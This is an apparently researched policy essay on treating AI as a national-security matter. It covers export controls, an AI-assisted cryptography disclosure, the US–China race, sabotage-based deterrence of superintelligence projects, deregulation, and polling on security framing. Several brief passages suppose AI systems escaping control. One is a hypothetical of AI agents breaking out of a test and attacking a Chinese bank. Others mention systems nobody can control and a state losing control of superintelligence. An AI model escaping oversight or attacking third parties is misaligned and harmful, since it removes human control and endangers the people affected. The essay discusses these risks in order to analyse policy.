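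The controls can also hinder safety work. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be making that spread more likely. To test whether a model gives away controlled information about a pathogen, someone has to ask for it and an expert has to judge the answer. If the expert is a foreign national, showing her the answer could count as a deemed export, so a cautious company might use fewer experts.

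An author in Just Security points out that requiring licences for open models would also force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads one, which would end open access while doing little about misuse within the United States.

Independent testers of closed models depend on the developer's permission. In 2024 more than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies not to suspend or sue people who test models in good faith. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, outside testers lost access along with everyone else. The model returned with a new classifier, so any team measuring how well its safeguards resisted attack would have had to start again. Researchers with open weights don't have this problem, but they can study only models that are some months old.

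It is hard to say how much research all this has prevented, because the warnings about collaboration are mostly predictions and the June order lasted less than three weeks.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

Two announcements in the same week showed the difference between publishing a dangerous result and withholding one. On 30 November, after two weeks of rumours that an AI model had secretly broken a widely used form of encryption, Anthropic published four mathematical papers. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) explains that one describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These two recent encryption standards are meant to resist quantum computers, which could in principle break many older methods. The other three support the security of such systems.

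Anthropic's theoretical attack on advanced encryption is entirely impractical. Independent researchers told NPR that the quantum computer it needs would require more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Anthropic showed drafts of its papers to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing them. Because the papers were public, other experts could explain almost at once what was and wasn't at risk. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, since nothing else would make it more trustworthy.

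On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office issued a joint statement about AI and encryption. According to the statement, American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies judged that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". They did not identify the discoveries, the companies or the systems affected.

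The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's guidance lists several cryptographic methods to remove, including some that protect websites and sign software, but does not state that anyone has broken them. None of these methods had been approved for those networks. The list is therefore weak evidence of what the companies found.

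A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from those in Anthropic's papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Eight large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, supported the government's advice. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal."

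There is a good case for withholding the details for a while. Security researchers often give a software maker perhaps 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Replacing encryption takes much longer. Trump's June order on cryptography gave agencies until 2030 or 2031 to upgrade their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish. Upgrading also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes how intelligence agencies collect encrypted data now, hoping to read it later.

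Organisations have to decide what to replace first, but a bank that was not briefed can't tell whether its systems are affected. Outside cryptographers can't check whether the threat is as limited as the agencies believe, or whether the recommended replacements avoid it.

Outside researchers can't tell from the NSA's record how far to trust it. In the 1970s the agency helped to revise a national encryption standard, DES, without explaining the design. Many cryptographers suspected a secret weakness, but outsiders later rediscovered a method of attack and found that the unexplained choices had strengthened DES against it. The NSA had also favoured a shorter key, which weakened DES. Later it promoted a random-number generator that researchers suspected of containing a backdoor, and NIST withdrew that standard in 2014 after leaked documents added to the suspicion. In both cases, outsiders had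 to do their own analysis to tell whether the agency had protected them.

The government could tell people more without publishing an attack. It could name the affected type of encryption, let a wider group of independent cryptographers review the discovery, and set a date for releasing the details. If the attack works in practice, a company could prove it without revealing the method by solving a public puzzle that it could not otherwise have solved. Naming the type of encryption would give foreign codebreakers a hint, but they have presumably already read the NSA's list of methods to remove.

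## Competition with China and the case for or against regulation

Restricting an American open model achieves little if a Chinese company publishes one that is just as capable, and many people apply the same reasoning to any regulation of AI. Like many supporters of regulation, they believe advanced AI will help decide which countries are secure. Those supporters conclude that the government should control such a dangerous technology, while opponents conclude that it should remove whatever slows American companies down, because a rival may develop it first.

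Much of the disagreement is about how long the American lead is and how China would respond to American caution. Suppose releasing a powerful new model untested carries a 10 per cent risk of a disaster that would hurt both countries, and three months of tests would halve the risk. If the American lead is eight months, an American developer can run the tests and still release first. If the lead is two months, a Chinese developer that skips the tests releases first, so the world still runs the 10 per cent risk and the United States comes second. If both countries ran the tests, the risk would be 5 per cent and the American developer would still release first. A short lead is therefore an argument either for skipping the tests or for an agreement with China that both countries will run them, depending on whether each side could trust the other to keep it.

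The actual lead seems to be between these two cases. CAISI's 2026 evaluations found two Chinese models to be between four and eight months behind. Many rules would also cause delays of less than three months. The voluntary government review, for example, lasts at most 30 days. A rule requiring companies to protect their model weights better would probably lengthen the lead, since stolen weights shorten it.

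"Arms race" may also be the wrong term. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, found that scholars mostly reject it for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon. They accept that an arms race in military AI is possible. The review also describes a model that combines a nuclear rivalry with a race for a patent. In that model, the race is especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched, and spending on safety can backfire by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

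### The case for a state-led project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He noted that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms multiplied that by roughly three, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. If this continued, he thought, AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies could then run vast numbers of these systems at once and might fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. The result would be superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compared the military advantage of having it a year or more before anyone else to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991.

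Aschenbrenner also thought that AI companies guarded their secrets so badly that China would steal them, and that no start-up was fit to manage superintelligence. He therefore expected the government to be running some kind of national project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through contracts like those it has with aircraft makers. He wanted a long lead partly for safety, since a developer two years ahead can take months to make sure its systems work as intended.

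A crash program might shorten the lead it is supposed to protect, because China would have a strong reason to start one of its own. The government would also contribute less to AI than it did to the atomic bomb, which no company would have built for profit. In the March 2025 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht argues that commercial demand, private investment and competition between American companies already drive AI forward, and that nationalization could weaken all three. Since then, the government has taken several steps towards control over frontier models, but companies still build and pay for them.

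### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against a crash program to build superintelligence because they expected rivals to respond. Hendrycks is a safety researcher, Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company with a large defence contract.

In the 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state about to build superintelligence would endanger its rivals, because it could use the system to dominate them or lose control of it and harm everyone. The rivals would therefore try to stop the project. They might begin by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training runs, then attack the data center's power supply, and in the extreme case bomb the data center. If every state expected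 this, none would make an open bid for dominance. The three called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also wanted to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and to make more chips in the United States.

The threat of sabotage deters a government only if rivals are likely to notice its project in time to stop it. Suppose the government values winning at 10 and being sabotaged at −5. If p is the chance that rivals detect and stop the project, trying is worth 10(1 − p) − 5p, which is positive only if p is less than two-thirds. Rivals may be able to exceed that threshold while progress depends on enormous data centers that satellites can see. They are less likely to do so if progress comes from better algorithms running on computers that a company already has.

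It is also unclear what would justify an attack. Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an unmistakable act, but a government trying to stop a rival's AI project would have to strike first, on a guess about what an unfinished model might become. Nothing obvious distinguishes a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial training run. Sabotage based on a wrong guess could start the war it was meant to prevent. No such attack is publicly known, so the theory remains untested.

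### Deregulation as a security policy

Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the race in an executive order of 11 December 2025. He declared that the United States was competing with adversaries for supremacy in AI and that its companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.

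The order could not cancel any state law by itself. Congress could, but had declined to that summer. The House had passed a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Trump's main example of a bad state law was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. A rule about hiring software seems unlikely to affect the military balance with China. But his reasoning applies equally to a 2025 California law that requires frontier developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, and a defence official would presumably want such reports. The better argument for the order is that complying with 50 sets of rules is expensive, especially for small companies. That supports a single federal standard, which Trump also asked his advisers to draft, more than it supports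 having no rules.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every month gained by moving faster does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He thinks this belief rests on the assumptions that a technological lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation, and that a country which races ahead without safeguards ends up safer.

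On the first point, Abiri counters that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. CAISI's tests showed that a single figure like that can hide a much larger gap in hacking, but even CAISI measured the overall American lead in months. On the second point, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can spur invention. He acknowledges that much of the research is about environmental regulation, which makes it weak evidence about an industry where a few months can matter.

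His third and strongest point is that deregulation increases the danger in each of three periods. In the near term, it leaves cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation unchecked. Later, it removes safeguards that keep biological weapons out of reach of small groups, such as the screening of DNA orders. In the long run, it pushes countries to deploy systems that nobody can control. When every country does this, all of them become more vulnerable, whoever is ahead. The attack on Hugging Face is a small example, since the American lead over China did not prevent it.

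Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, by contrast, argues in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. He has a point, since defenders with better models can find and fix flaws sooner. That makes the lead valuable, but it doesn't show whether a particular rule would reduce it much. Some officials hold both views. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, has spoken of the risk of not being first, but he also insists that companies are responsible for what their agents do.

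The argument that the US is in an AI race with China is useful to companies. AI Now Institute's *US China AI race* describes how they have used it to resist antitrust and privacy rules and to ask for public money. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, on an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Companies with an interest in the argument can still be right about China, but officials have reason to ask how much delay a particular rule would cause.

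### Predictions that bring on a race

Safety advocates can also invoke China, and Leicht worries about the consequences. In March 2025 he saw little sign that the government was treating AI as a military technology. Its defence contracts for AI were small, and Trump had presented Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on computing for OpenAI, almost entirely in civilian terms. Yet companies, contractors and advocates kept predicting that the security agencies would soon take over.

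Each group had a motive. Large AI companies gain from close ties to the government that start-ups can't match, and defence contractors gain contracts. Safety advocates needed Republican support, and Republicans who would not regulate a commercial product might agree to controls on a strategic one. According to Leicht, others then adapt their proposals to the policy they expect, funding and draft laws follow, and the policy is eventually adopted without much debate about whether it should be.

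Safety advocates could lose badly if AI safety is treated as a national-security matter. Leicht thinks military competition would encourage more corner-cutting than commercial competition does. Secrecy would let officials dismiss outside experts for not having seen the classified evidence. He also thinks the change would be nearly irreversible, because agencies rarely give up budgets or secrets.

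The agencies did get involved, as predicted, but probably not because of the predictions. In *Locked Down* (August 2026), Leicht now expects securitization to continue and attributes it mostly to real dangers and frightened officials. Mythos and the Hugging Face attack alarmed the government more than any essay could have, and Bessent got involved because small banks were worried about hacking. Years of talk about security may still have influenced who was given the job of responding. A government used to thinking of AI as a consumer product might have responded to Mythos by increasing the Commerce Department's funding.

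Leicht no longer thinks opponents can stop securitization by opposing it directly, so he wants to spread the power it creates among civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators. He mentions that two independent organisations, Redwood Research and METR, investigated the Hugging Face attack, and suggests that many people would have been much less comfortable leaving the investigation to an intelligence agency. He also wants Congress to pass a modest law soon, even if it is imperfect, because laws written in a panic after a disaster tend to give the executive more power.

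### A threat to one nation or to everyone

Securitization need not set countries against each other. In 2009 Buzan and Wæver used the term "macrosecuritization" for presenting something as a threat to a group much larger than one nation, such as humanity. The political scientist Nathan Sears later applied the idea to nuclear weapons, AI and other dangers that could destroy civilization. Getting ahead of China is the natural response if the threat to the United States is China's AI, but cooperation makes more sense if advanced AI threatens everyone, including China.

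Sears mostly studied failures. Great powers often recognize a common danger and then return to competing over it. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control atomic energy, but it wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. Governments did agree to ban biological weapons in 1972, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its program. Agreeing that a weapon threatens humanity is evidently not enough if neither side can check what the other is doing.

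*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* is sceptical of basing AI policy on threats at all. It recommends managing AI as a set of risks through ordinary policymaking, because this allows more lasting and cooperative responses. This approach suits slow problems better than sudden ones, but governments also cooperate on sudden problems, such as air crashes and epidemics, without needing a foreign enemy.

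### Talks with Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. At the White House on 24 September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They nevertheless agreed to hold regular talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

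Bessent described its aims on 10 November, in a speech covered by The Straits Times in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments would exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. They would also set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. If an American company's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate unless Washington quickly explained that it wasn't. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons.

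The most concrete result so far came from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement. Under the narrower version, a general could approve an operation and let software choose the targets.

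Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should stay in charge of military AI appears in no written statement from their talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how it would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement was narrower, but both governments put it in writing.

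Neither country has slowed down. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. China threatened countermeasures. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted that the two leaders had announced no major breakthrough. At the summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but added that "we have to be careful".

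The talks show that two governments can compete over chips and still agree on measures against accidents, which counts against the view that rivalry rules out any cooperation. But none of the measures so far requires either side to delay or give up a model. Exchanging advice on how to test models also doesn't commit either side to testing them, and the two-month lead in the earlier example would require that commitment. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

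### Whether a security framing wins support

Safety advocates who talk about national security usually hope to persuade people who are not moved by arguments about safety. A researcher could test whether this works fairly easily by describing the same rule, such as compulsory testing before release, to two random groups. One group would hear that the rule protects against accidents, and the other that it protects against foreign attackers. With about 1,500 people in each group, the researcher could reliably detect a difference of five percentage points in support. Such experiments are hard to find, so for now advocates are claiming a persuasive effect that has not been measured.

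GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 survey experiment with 2,000 American adults. Everyone first read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles. The first quoted a National Security Council official and urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk to warn that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave a similar warning and included an appeal by Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of everyone. All respondents then rated two statements, one in favour of more military AI even if it worsened the race, and one in favour of cooperating with China, for example on common safety standards.

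Only the Musk article made much difference, reducing agreement with the statement about investing in military AI by 27 per cent. The appeal to stay ahead of China changed little. However, even people who read no article had been told about an arms race, so the experiment can't show the effect of the race framing itself. Answers to the statements about investing in military AI and cooperating with China were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so most people didn't see the two as opposites.

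*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested messages about AI policy on American state legislators. Compared with a control message, expert information raised their engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. Legislators responded equally to ethical and economic framings, and LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports the same result in both parties. If economic competitiveness doesn't engage legislators more than ethics does, national security may not either, but the study measured engagement with the messages, not willingness to vote for a law.

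*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. This suggests that warning of a threat to humanity is a poor way to rally the public. In an experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in seven countries judged policies whose features varied. They preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones, and the preference for international rules was clearest for military AI.

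Polls suggest that Americans want the United States to lead in AI but also want stricter rules. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June, only 22 per cent said it was not too or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports an April poll in which most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result.

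The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, reported another June poll in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). Of 1,007 likely voters, 78 per cent preferred mandatory standards for the most advanced AI and 8 per cent preferred no regulation. AIPI's question referred to "safety and security standards", so the result can't show which of the two words appealed to respondents.

Officials' decisions may be a better test than public opinion, since a few officials have made most of the decisions. The Trump administration dismissed AI safety in 2025 but set up a testing scheme in 2026, after people began describing the danger as cyberattacks. This is some evidence that security arguments can persuade officials who reject safety arguments. But Mythos appeared at the same time, and it might have changed their minds regardless of how people described the danger.
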